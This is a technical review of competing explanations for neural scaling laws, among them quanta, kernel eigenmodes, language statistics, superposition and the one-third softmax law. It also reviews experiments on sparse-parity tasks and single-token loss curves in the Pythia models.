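A kernel method makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. Some very wide networks behave almost like kernel methods, because their internal features barely change during training. The advantage for theory is that a kernel splits the target function into independent patterns, its eigenmodes, each learned at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue. Let w_k be the loss that eigenmode k contributes at the start and λ_k its eigenvalue. With squared error and gradient descent, in suitable units of time,

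excess(t) = sum over k of w_k × exp(−2·λ_k·t)

This is the gradual-decay sum with eigenvalues in place of use frequencies. If w_k and λ_k are both proportional to k^-(1+alpha), the exponent for training time is again alpha/(1+alpha). In 2020, Bordelon and colleagues worked out the corresponding theory for the number of training examples. Michaud and colleagues describe the difference from their own model as summing over eigenmodes instead of quanta.

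The power law in the eigenvalues can come from a manifold. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of wave patterns with frequencies up to some limit grows as that limit raised to the power d, so the k-th lowest frequency is proportional to k^(1/d). If the kernel weakens each pattern by a fixed power of its frequency, the eigenvalues follow a power law in k. Zhao and Ren derive this from Weyl's law, a theorem that counts such patterns. The manifold account, which uses cells, can therefore describe the same situation as the kernel account, which uses waves.

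Eigenmodes usually extend over many inputs, so the error on a single token is a sum of contributions that fade at different rates. Some contributions are positive and others negative, so the loss on a token can rise for a while if one contribution fades before another that it was offsetting, even though every eigenmode is steadily improving. This would be a poor explanation for a long plateau followed by a rapid fall.

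The main doubt about applying kernel theory to language models is that their features change during training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that these models learn to represent syntax and meaning. They conclude that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance, and propose a theory based on the statistics of text.

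### Learning to use longer contexts

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory uses two properties of a body of text. First, the next token is easier to predict with more preceding text. The lowest achievable loss given n preceding tokens approaches a floor as n grows, and the remaining gap is proportional to n^-gamma. Second, the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, falling as n^-beta for tokens n positions apart.

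A training set gives only a noisy estimate of these links. With D tokens, the noise is proportional to D^(-1/2), so a network can detect a link across n tokens only if n^-beta exceeds D^(-1/2). The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2·beta)). Substituting this distance for n in the first law gives an excess loss proportional to D^-(gamma/(2·beta)), so

alpha_D = gamma/(2·beta)

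Cagnetta and colleagues estimated gamma at 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of children's stories generated by OpenAI's models, and 0.265 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Doubling the usable distance therefore removes about 20 percent of the excess loss on the stories and 17 percent on the articles. Each doubling requires 2^(2·beta) times as much data.

They then trained transformers of two designs from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed well with the formula, which has no parameters fitted to the scaling curve. When they rescaled the data by n^(2·beta) and the loss by n^-gamma, the loss curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto one. This is a harder test than matching a single exponent, because the same values of beta and gamma have to align all the curves.

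The estimate of gamma depends partly on neural networks. Nobody can calculate the lowest achievable loss for long contexts directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Different model designs gave consistent values, which suggests that gamma mainly reflects the text. Their theory also assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within the usable distance, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

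Suppose a token is predictable only from a name that appeared 300 tokens earlier. Its loss should barely improve until the training set is large enough to reveal links across that distance. As the training set grows, the loss would stay flat and then fall, which also fits a discrete skill. But here the distance to the useful clue determines when the loss falls, whereas in the quanta hypothesis it depends on how often a skill is used. Cagnetta and colleagues derive curves averaged over many tokens, so their theory doesn't predict how sharply the loss on one token should fall.

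### Features that overlap

In all the accounts so far, the exponent comes from a property of the data. A power law can also come from the network itself, through superposition. A model's width, m, is the number of dimensions in which it represents each token, typically a few thousand. Models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

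The size of this interference depends on how much the feature directions overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.0005 at 2,000. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, it also falls as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore proposed superposition as a source of neural scaling in 2025. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), this inverse-width law holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, which mainly change its constant. Widening the network reduces interference for all the features at once, so tokens don't have to be learned one after another.

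Superposition can also change the order of learning within one training run. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a narrower student network, in which a fixed random projection compressed the 1,024 features into 512 dimensions or fewer. The output stage could suppress some of the resulting interference. In the middle of training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1, regardless of the feature frequencies. Without superposition, frequencies proportional to i^-1.1 should give an exponent of only 0.09.

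The losses on single features changed just as much. Without superposition, the network had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features after 1,000 units of training time, and the losses on the rest had hardly fallen. With superposition, the losses on frequent and rare features fell together, because each adjustable weight received a mixture of signals from all the features. If language models learned like this, the quanta hypothesis would be wrong about both the order and the suddenness of learning.

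There are good reasons not to apply this directly to language models. The projection was random and fixed, while a language model learns how to arrange its features and can give common ones more capacity. An exponent of 1 is also far above the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data. The loss fell fast only until the narrow network ran out of capacity. Chen and colleagues can explain why mixing makes the features improve at similar rates, but not why the exponent should be 1.

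### The one-third law

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) finds that a power law can also come from the softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. To put nearly all the probability on one token, a model has to score that token far above the others, so the scores have to keep growing during training.

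Suppose a network already ranks the options correctly and only has to increase the overall scale of its scores, s. On some inputs, the best two options are nearly tied. If their scores differ by Δ when s is 1, the gap at scale s is s·Δ. The loss is negligible once this gap is much larger than 1, so only inputs with Δ below about 1/s still contribute. If close calls of every degree occur, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Gradient descent increases s in proportion to the slope of the loss:

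ds/dt is proportional to 1/s²

So s³ grows in proportion to t, the number of training steps weighted by the learning rate. The scale grows as t^(1/3) and the excess loss falls as t^(-1/3), so halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. This requires varied inputs and sharply peaked answers in the data, but no power law in the frequencies.

A transformer also uses a softmax in each attention head, to set how much information it takes from each earlier token. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) describes a small model with one softmax in the middle and one at the end. The researchers varied how sharply peaked each softmax's output had to become. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one softmax had a sharp target, but it could fall much faster when both targets were soft.

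In Pythia, the scores in some attention heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3 late in training, while the scores in the final softmax did not. The loss also fell with an exponent close to 1/3. The growth of the scores is more informative, because many theories can produce a loss exponent of 1/3. The quanta hypothesis, for example, produces this exponent for data and training steps if alpha is 0.5.

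The derivation also implies that the loss on a single token falls very gradually. With two options, the loss on an input is ln(1 + exp(−s·Δ)). For this loss to fall from 90 to 10 percent of its starting value, s has to grow 18-fold, which takes about 6,000 times as much training while the one-third law holds. A rapid fall on a token would need another cause, such as the network first learning to rank the options correctly.

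Both mechanisms may operate in the same network. Suppose the use frequencies follow a power law and the loss on each skill has a t^(-1/3) tail. By the condition on f given earlier, the total loss falls with the smaller of the two exponents, 1/3 and alpha/(1+alpha). Rare skills therefore limit progress the most when alpha is below 0.5, and the slow growth of the scores does when alpha is above 0.5.

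Liu and Gore go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, while the data and details of the architecture change only the constants. Their formula adds the one-third law to an inverse-width term from superposition and an inverse-depth term, which arises because errors in separate layers average out. A transformer of width m and depth l has about 12·m²·l parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and the width and depth terms both fall as N^(-1/3). When a model is trained on fresh text throughout, the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, so alpha_D is also 1/3. Under the quanta hypothesis, an alpha_D of 1/3 would instead require an alpha_N of 1/2.

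This seems to contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, whose exponent depends on the text. But both could be right about their own conditions, because Cagnetta and colleagues study networks that have learned all they can from a limited data set, while Liu and Gore describe networks limited by training time. One could test Liu and Gore's claim by changing only the statistics of the text and seeing whether the slope of the training curve changes.

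### How deep the disagreement goes

Like the quanta hypothesis, the kernel account has units that are learned in a fixed order. Gradient descent learns the eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues first, so at any moment a network has learned the early eigenmodes and barely started on the late ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to a travelling wave. However, the boundary between learned and unlearned eigenmodes is wide. At alpha = 0.4, when the eigenmode at rank 1,000 has 10 percent of its loss left, the one at rank 9,000 still has 90 percent. Networks with several layers and small starting weights can have a much narrower boundary, as the two-weight example shows. The two accounts differ in how wide the boundary is, and in whether the units learned correspond to recognisable skills or to patterns spread across many inputs.

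Brill's model contains both discrete tasks and smooth approximation, and gives conditions for each. It represents all possible inputs as a grid, in which two neighbouring inputs are connected if the same function can handle both. Writing a sonnet and writing a Python program, for example, require different functions. Connected inputs form clusters. Brill assumes that the encoding of inputs has no particular relation to the structure of the task, and therefore treats the connections as random.

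Percolation theory, the mathematics of random clusters, then gives the cluster sizes. When few neighbours are connected, all the clusters are small. Above a critical share of connections, one giant cluster contains most of the connected inputs. At the critical share, the sizes follow a power law. On a grid with at least six dimensions, the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^-2, so alpha is 1. This gives a reason for the power law in use frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume.

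Above the critical share, the network essentially has one large function to approximate, as in Sharma and Kaplan's account. At or below it, the network has to approximate many separate functions, one on each cluster, but each cluster still has an internal dimension d. The loss on a cluster falls as n^(-c/d), where n is the network capacity used for that cluster. The constant c is 4 for piecewise linear approximation and 2 for piecewise constant.

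How the total loss scales with network size then depends on whether c/d or alpha is larger. If c/d is much larger than alpha, the network quickly learns any cluster it starts on, so the loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has reached and falls as N^-alpha. If c/d is much smaller, most extra capacity goes into refining the largest clusters, and the loss falls as N^(-c/d). For scaling with data, the smaller of the exponents c/d and alpha/(1+alpha) likewise dominates.

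At the critical share, d is 4, so a ReLU network has c/d = 1, which equals alpha. This puts the network at the start of the transition between the two regimes for network size. For data, alpha/(1+alpha) is only 1/2, so the number of clusters learned matters more than how well the network approximates each one.

The predicted exponents make the model hard to apply to language. With alpha at 1, the model gives a data exponent of 1/2, about five times what Kaplan and colleagues measured. The exponent for network size is also too high, although Brill measures size in independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to parameters. Language might lie above the critical share, where a high-dimensional manifold would give a small exponent, but the explanation would then again depend on smooth approximation of a single function. Brill tested the scaling formulas only on artificial data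 generated from percolation simulations.

Brill's clusters are also not quanta in the strict sense. A token's loss could stay flat until the network starts on the relevant cluster, but it would then keep falling gradually as the approximation improved. A single token might therefore show a sudden onset without a sudden finish. The accounts differ more clearly in such curves than in the mean loss:

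| Account | Source of the power law | Expected loss curve for a single token | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Use frequencies of skills | A plateau, a rapid fall and a second plateau over training steps | Gradual falls on tokens that depend on only one skill |
| Gradually learned skills | Use frequencies of skills | Exponential decay, with most of the fall spread over a 22-fold range of training time | Many much narrower falls |
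| Manifold | Dimension of the data | A slow power-law fall as parameters or data grow | A measured dimension that does not match the exponent, or sudden falls between model sizes |
| Kernel eigenmodes | Eigenvalues of the kernel | A mixture of gradual decays, sometimes with temporary rises | Long plateaus followed by rapid falls on an ordinary time axis |
| Language statistics | Weakening links between distant tokens and the value of longer contexts | Little improvement until there is enough data to use a clue at the required distance | An order of learning unrelated to that distance |
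| Superposition | Overlap between features | A gradual fall with width, and a fall during training at a pace shared with other tokens | Rare features that stay unlearned while common ones are nearly complete |
| One-third law | Slow growth of softmax scores | A very slow fall once the model ranks the options correctly | A training exponent that changes with the skill frequencies in the data |
| Percolation, at or below the critical share | Sizes of random clusters | A plateau, then a gradual fall as the network refines its approximation | A rapid fall straight to a second plateau |

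## Controlled experiments: networks trained on known lists of skills

The rival accounts differ on the loss curve of a single skill. That curve is hard to measure in natural text because nobody knows which skills are needed to predict a given token. Researchers can instead invent a task with a known list of skills, train an ordinary network on it, and record the loss on each skill separately. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023 with a task they called multitask sparse parity.

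### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. In multitask sparse parity, every input begins with control bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it selects the subtask. The remaining bits are task bits. Each subtask has its own hidden subset of the task bits, and the correct answer is the parity of that subset.

In a small version with three subtasks and six task bits, the second subtask might use task bits 1, 4 and 6, and the third might use bits 3, 4 and 5. In the input 010 101101, the control bits 010 select the second subtask. Its three bits are 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1. Changing the control bits to 001 selects the third subtask, whose bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer becomes 0. The network receives only the input and the correct answer, and must learn which bits matter for each subtask.

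Flipping any of the three relevant bits flips their parity, so a network that uses only two of them does no better than chance and has a loss of 1 bit. Using all three brings the loss to 0. Learning any subtask therefore reduces the loss on that subtask by the same 1 bit, so the theory's assumption of equal gains is true by design.

The full experiment had 500 subtasks, each using one of the 161,700 possible subsets of 3 bits from 100 task bits. Michaud and colleagues set alpha to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35 percent of inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 10 and 500 units. To study network size and training steps, they trained for 200,000 steps with a fresh batch of 20,000 inputs at each step. To study data, they trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million inputs. The smallest set more likely than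 not has no example of the rarest subtask, and the largest has about 290.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat, fell and flattened again. The falls came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the mean loss declined smoothly along an approximate power law. The results looked similar for network size and amount of data, with each subtask having a rough threshold in both above which networks learned it. The curves for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

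### Where the exponents miss

The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. At alpha = 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps is 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. They attribute the gap to the learning times, which grew as p_k^-0.81, but putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35.

When they repeated the experiment with other values of alpha, the exponent for steps was consistently higher than predicted. The exponent for data was well above the prediction at small alpha, and the exponent for parameters was too low at small alpha and too high at large alpha. They suspect early stopping caused the mismatch for data, because they recorded each network at its lowest mean test loss and some subtasks were learned only after that point. When they counted those subtasks too, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(1+alpha)), as the theory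 predicts.

The length of the list probably matters too. The theory assumes an endless tail of rare quanta, but this list stops at the 500th subtask. Between the 10th and the 100th subtask, the share of inputs still unsolved falls with an average exponent of about 0.61 instead of 0.4. This would make all the curves too steep, especially at small alpha. That could explain the errors for steps and data, but not the one for parameters, where the curves at small alpha were too shallow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that network size may affect both how well training works and how much a network can hold.

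The qualitative prediction held, but the quantitative one held only loosely, even in a task built to satisfy the theory. Exponents measured on language would therefore be only weak evidence for or against the quanta hypothesis, whether they roughly matched or differed by a similar amount.

### Progress that the loss does not show

A network can change while its loss curve is flat. A year before the multitask experiment, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied networks learning one sparse parity. Almost all of them went through a long plateau and then a rapid fall in error. The researchers wanted to know what was happening in the networks during the plateau.

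Two results suggest that the networks did not learn by random search, in which training changes the weights at random until they happen to hit the right bits. If they had, the change inside the network would have been as sudden as the change in its answers. Random search would sometimes succeed early, since its first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any other single try, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million training runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs that began from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times, which would be strange if success were a matter of luck during training.

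Their explanation is that the average gradient already contains a faint signal about which bits are relevant. Training steadily amplifies this signal, but the network's answers improve only once the signal is strong.

Adding a third weight to the earlier two-weight example shows how this can happen. Suppose the product of the weights u, v and w has a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − uvw)², and all three weights start at 0.01. Each weight grows tenfold, to 0.1, in the first 90 units of time, but their product is then still only 0.001, and the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.499. Ten units later, the loss is below 0.04. The weights grow continuously throughout, but the loss barely changes for the first 90 percent of the time. Barak and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions of its input. On large problems, under continuous-time gradient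 descent, the network's error rate is at least 49 percent for nearly all of the time before it succeeds.

The plateau also depends on the network. On the same sparse parity task, the plateau disappeared when the hidden layer had 100 or 1,000 units that each raised their input to the k-th power, and the error fell steadily from the start. An abrupt transition therefore depends on both the task and the network, so a list of skills in the data does not guarantee one by itself.

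The parity experiments count against one rival explanation, at least for this task, in which a network's internal features stay fixed during training. Some of the successful networks had only one hidden unit. At such sizes, no fixed kernel can fit all the sparse parities well, so these networks must have changed their features during training.

### Quiet features

Hidden progress on a parity consists of growing weights, which are hard to interpret as partial skills. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for recognisable intermediate results instead in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching through a graph. For each training budget, they chose the best combination of network size, data and settings. As the budget grew, the loss on six of the ten tasks changed slowly and then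 fell rapidly. On four of those six, including addition, it barely changed until it dropped nearly to zero.

Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks were computing the steps of the standard algorithm, such as the carry, the bit passed from one column to the next. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the network's internal activity, and compared the results with probes on untrained networks. For the early columns of a 16-bit sum, the probes could detect the carry before the loss fell. The researchers call such intermediate results quiet features. They suggest that the loss barely moves because a few correct carries don't help much until the network has learned the rest of the procedure.

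A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also removed the detected direction from the network's activity. Removing the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But removing another supposed quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect in 16-bit addition and raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition.

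The addition networks in these tests had near-zero loss, so they had already learned the task. The tests show that a finished network relies on the carry, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later drop. In the networks with the largest training budgets, many quiet features were again harder to detect, perhaps because those networks had found another representation. Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this.

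They also found that abruptness depended on the length of the problem. One task was to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. With 8 numbers, learning didn't divide into a slow and a fast phase, but the two phases appeared as the lists grew longer.

### Two kinds of suddenness

A skill can appear suddenly in a network's predictions even if the weights behind it changed gradually. The derivation of the power law concerns only the predictions, because the mean loss is an average over them. But Michaud and colleagues also hope that researchers could understand a network by listing its quanta. That requires discrete structure inside the network, which the work on parity and on quiet features gives reason to doubt.

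The dispute is hard to settle because the hypothesis has no formal definition of discreteness. Michaud and colleagues present it as a set of informal conjectures, and they describe the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete as probably their riskiest. In practice, researchers choose a threshold. In the parity experiment, a subtask counted as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits. A loss that falls gradually also crosses such a threshold at a particular moment, so the crossing is not evidence of a jump.

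### Frequency divided by difficulty

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026), a study from Sakana AI, returns to the parity task with a more detailed theory of the order in which networks learn skills. Minniti and colleagues point out that frequency alone can't determine this order, since some skills are harder than others.

Their argument adds difficulty to the earlier reasoning about why rare skills take longer. Suppose a share p of examples needs a certain missing skill and pushes the weights towards it with an average strength s, while the other examples have no systematic effect. If the learning rate is eta, each step of gradient descent moves the weights a distance of about eta·p·s towards the skill. If the skill is a distance d away, the network needs

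T ≈ d/(eta·p·s)

steps to learn it. Minniti and colleagues combine d and s into one measure of difficulty, d/s, which they call conditional complexity. At a fixed learning rate, learning time is then proportional to difficulty divided by frequency, and the network should next learn whichever available skill has the highest frequency divided by difficulty. A skill used on 4 percent of examples takes as long as one used on 1 percent if it is four times as difficult.

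The complexity is conditional because it depends on what the network can already do. Computing x^8 directly may be hard, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times in a row. A rare skill can therefore come before a more common one if its parts are already in place. (They also cite work in which skills fall one after another, like dominoes.)

If difficulty grows with rank k as k^delta, the exponent for data changes from alpha/(1+alpha) to alpha/(1+alpha+delta). By this formula, the learning times in the 2023 experiment correspond to a delta of about −0.27, meaning that rarer parities needed fewer examples each. This value describes the mismatch but does not explain it, because the formula can fit any order of learning if difficulty is inferred from learning time. The formula makes a prediction only when difficulty can be measured independently of learning time.

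### The Sakana parity experiments

Minniti and colleagues first made the tasks as equal in difficulty as they could. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 64 parities of two bits each, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The loss on each task fell sharply, but at different times, and the mean loss fell much more gradually. Its transition was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. This ratio is partly due to the chosen frequencies, because the most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest, which spread the learning times over a wide range. With equal frequencies, the losses would have fallen closer together.

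Frequency predicted the order of learning well but not perfectly. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the tasks strictly from most common to rarest. It was −0.77 and −0.71 with new starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 when the researchers reassigned the frequencies among the tasks. Something other than frequency also influenced the timing, even though every task was a parity of two bits. The researchers point to differences in how training proceeds on each task and to input bits shared between tasks.

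In the next experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private part, the value of a single bit, with a parity of three bits that it shared with seven other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. This rule determines the lowest possible average loss at each stage of learning. A network that knows neither part can only give the answer 1 a probability of 3/4, so its loss is 0.81 bits. Once it knows one part, it is certain of the answer when that part is 0 and has to guess when it is 1, so its loss falls to 0.5 bits. Once it knows both parts, its loss is zero.

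The loss on one highlighted task fell in two steps. The network had learned the private part by step 750, and the loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps. At step 11,400, the network first answered every test case correctly. Such a task is polygenic in the terms of the quanta hypothesis, and the experiment shows how the loss on a polygenic token could look when its two parts are learned at very different times. With dozens of parts, the steps would be too small to distinguish from gradual learning, so a smooth curve for a single token cannot refute the hypothesis.

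The staircase comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that matching the predicted levels does not prove that the network computes the two parts separately. The network answered all 32 tasks perfectly at its best checkpoint, but only 28 by the end of training.

A third experiment arranged the parities in trees, with each task's answer combining its own parity with the answer to the task above it. It tested whether the network would learn the upper task first and build on it. The upper task came first in all 96 comparisons when the lower tasks were only 1.1 times as common as the upper ones, but the lower task came first in 73 of the 96 when the lower tasks were five times as common. The network could evidently learn the lower tasks without first learning the upper ones, so the prerequisites set by the designer did not determine the order of learning.

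In a deeper tree, learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, almost exactly the −1 the theory assumes. Each extra level added about 14 percent to the learning time. Including depth raised the share of variation explained only from 91 to 93 percent, so difficulty mattered much less than frequency in these tasks.

### Fitted exponents in the tree task

Minniti and colleagues also tested the predicted exponents on trees of parities. They varied the width of a network from 8 to 512 units to measure the exponent for parameters, and followed single training runs on fresh examples to measure the exponent for data. The table also gives separate fits for the earlier and later parts of each of these runs.

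| Chosen alpha (predicted alpha_N) | Measured alpha_N | Predicted data exponent | Measured, whole interval | Earlier part | Later part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The exponents for parameters are within 6 percent of the prediction, closer than in the 2023 experiment. However, some networks temporarily forgot tasks late in training, and the researchers decided which checkpoints to use after seeing these failures. They say anyone repeating the experiment should decide how to choose checkpoints beforehand.

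The exponents for data are much less convincing. The slope falls by 43 to 73 percent from the earlier to the later part of the same run, so the curve has no single exponent over that range. The predicted value lies between the two slopes in every row, so fitting over a suitably chosen interval could give an exponent close to it. A curve can bend this much and still look straight on logarithmic axes, even when the experimenter has built the power law into the data.

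### Naming numbers

In the last part of the study, Minniti and colleagues used a task closer to language. They trained a small three-layer transformer to turn digits into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". The training data contained only 300 numbers of up to six digits. The researchers didn't specify which skills the network should learn, although the rules for naming numbers are short and well understood.

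To find candidate quanta, the researchers estimated how much each stretch of training lowered the loss on each predicted word, layer by layer. They approximated the resulting table as a sum of a few components, each with a list of the words it helps to predict and a curve showing when it made progress. Thirteen components met their criterion. Three made nearly all their progress at the very start of training, and most of the others did so in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

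The method requires components to be all-or-nothing across words but not sudden in time, so the separate bands are the more interesting result. The restriction also made the fit worse. On words held out from the fitting, the restricted components accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer, whereas the same number of unrestricted components accounted for 75 to 79 percent. About a fifth of the effects were negative, meaning that training made a prediction worse, and the restricted components cannot represent these.

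The researchers built a simplified model from the components, with about a third of the transformer's parameters. When both models received the correct preceding words, they chose the same next word 85 percent of the time. When they had to produce whole names on their own, errors accumulated, and the transformer got 70 percent of the names right while the simplified model got 46 percent. Of the 39 small units in the simplified model, 23 matched a simple description reasonably well, such as responding just after the word "hundred". But the researchers found no reusable unit for the zeros inside numbers such as 3002, where the transformer also made its worst mistakes.

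They also used the components to test the theory of learning order. They estimated each component's difficulty by counting how many groups of weights were effectively involved in learning it. Components with a higher ratio of frequency to this count tended to be learned earlier. The rank correlation between the ratio and learning time ranged from −0.74 to −0.78, depending on how finely they split the table. This is a better test than fitting difficulty to the learning times, but it comes from one training run, and the count is a crude measure of difficulty.

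Finally, the researchers reversed the procedure. They wrote a short program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta, and trained a model with that structure. They then trained an ordinary transformer to match this model's intermediate results as well as the correct words. The transformer's accuracy rose from 85 to 95 percent, and from 62 to 89 percent on numbers with zeros in the middle. A ready-made division into skills evidently helped the network, at least in this one run, but this does not show that networks divide a task this way on their own. The researchers have not yet reported the result of scrambling the intermediate targets, which would show whether the gain depends on the particular quanta they chose.

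### From parities to language

The parity experiments show that hundreds of abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth, roughly power-law mean in real networks, using standard architectures and training methods. This was not guaranteed, because the skills shared the same weights, and interference between them could have blurred the separate transitions or destroyed their order.

These experiments cannot show that language has this structure, because their designers built it in. They chose power-law frequencies, marked in every input which task it belonged to, and picked a function for which partial knowledge is no help. An artificial task can produce a smooth curve from either abrupt or gradual learning, depending on its design. In the matrix experiment by Chen and colleagues, which also had power-law frequencies, the smooth mean came from features that all improved gradually.

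Minniti and colleagues accept that complex skills may develop gradually, or may combine many routines that a network has only partly learned. On a parity, the loss is close to 1 bit before the network learns the subtask and close to 0 afterwards, with little in between. But Michaud and colleagues found no such division into two groups when they measured the Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens of text. Either most tokens depend on several quanta, or language models learn much of what they know gradually.

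## Observation: the loss on single tokens

To find out whether predicting natural text involves skills like the parities, researchers can follow the loss on one token in one document and look for steps. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Pythia models, which all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English documents.

### Ten million tokens in seven models

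"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports the loss on about 10 million test tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that encode the vocabulary. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent alpha_N of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model deviated from this power law, so the fit excludes it.

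Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens that the model had given a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024, which is a loss of 5 to 10 bits.

The losses did not form the two peaks expected if every token depended on one all-or-nothing skill and every skill lowered the loss by the same number of bits. This rules out only the simplest version of the quanta hypothesis. The peaks would blur if the losses before and after learning differed from skill to skill. The unpredictability of text would also blur them. Suppose a sentence has one continuation with a probability of 1/2 and 64 others with a probability of 1/128 each. Even a perfect forecast then has a loss of 1 bit half of the time and 7 bits the other half.

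The change in a token's loss from one model to the next is more informative. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and barely moved at the others, but on most it improved at several sizes. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a sudden drop means most of the improvement came within a two- or threefold increase in parameters. These curves show only how loss changes with model size, and a loss that drops suddenly between two sizes may still have fallen gradually while each model trained.

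### Tokens that depend on several skills

Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual curves by proposing that those tokens are polygenic, meaning that several skills help predict each one. For example, a token might have a loss of 9 bits before the model has learned anything useful. Grammar might remove 3 bits by ruling out everything except nouns, the topic of the document another 3, and a fact about the person being discussed the last 3. If networks acquire these skills at different sizes, the loss falls in three steps. With thirty skills that each remove 0.3 bits, the curve would look smooth.

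Most words quite plausibly depend on many skills, but this reply is too flexible to be a good defence of the hypothesis. With seven model sizes, six quanta are enough to reproduce any falling curve exactly, so no such curve could count against the claim that discrete skills produce it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that using the labels "monogenic" and "polygenic" already assumes the hypothesis. They also accept that scaling may change everything a network learns instead of adding to it.

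Considering many tokens together makes the hypothesis testable again, because tokens share quanta. If continuing a numbered list is a single quantum, every token that depends on it should improve at the same point in training, and a fairly short list of these points should account for millions of loss curves. Minniti and colleagues tried something similar with their number-naming transformer and found that all-or-nothing components fitted clearly worse than unrestricted ones. Researchers could instead use the model's internals to identify the skills a token depends on, for example with gradient clustering or a later method called POLCA, and then predict that token's loss curve.

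A single drop in loss does not prove that a token is monogenic either. If a prediction requires three pieces of knowledge and any two are useless without the third, the loss drops only once, when the network learns the last of them. The number of drops in a curve therefore may not match the number of skills behind it.

### Steps that appear by chance

Each model in the original Pythia suite comes from a single training run. A run depends on its seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A drop in a token's loss between two model sizes could therefore come from the larger size or from a lucky seed. Michaud and colleagues raised the second possibility themselves.

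Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made the objection more specific by pointing out that among millions of noisy curves, some will look like steps by chance. In an extreme case, suppose the loss on a token is pure noise, and each of the seven models has a high or a low loss with equal probability. Of the 128 possible patterns, 6 start high, drop once and stay low, so almost 5 percent of the 10 million tokens, or about 470,000, would look like steps. Real losses are much less noisy, but even if only one token in 10,000 looked like a step by accident, there would be a thousand convincing examples to choose from.

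Michaud later checked the apparent steps across several seeds of the 160-million-parameter model. Many turned out to be partial progress that varied from seed to seed. This weakens the best evidence from 2023, because the tokens that seemed most clearly monogenic were also the most likely to have loss curves shaped by a particular training run.

How much this observation weakens the hypothesis depends on the separate runs. Suppose five runs have a loss of 8 bits on a token and five have a loss of zero. The average is 4 bits, although each run has either learned the skill or not. If all ten runs instead have a loss of about 4 bits, the average is the same but each run has made partial progress. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested testing whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly. A smooth mean would not show whether single runs learn gradually, just as a group average could not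 show how a single rat learned. Partial progress within single runs would be stronger evidence against all-or-nothing learning, although a defender could again say that those tokens are polygenic.

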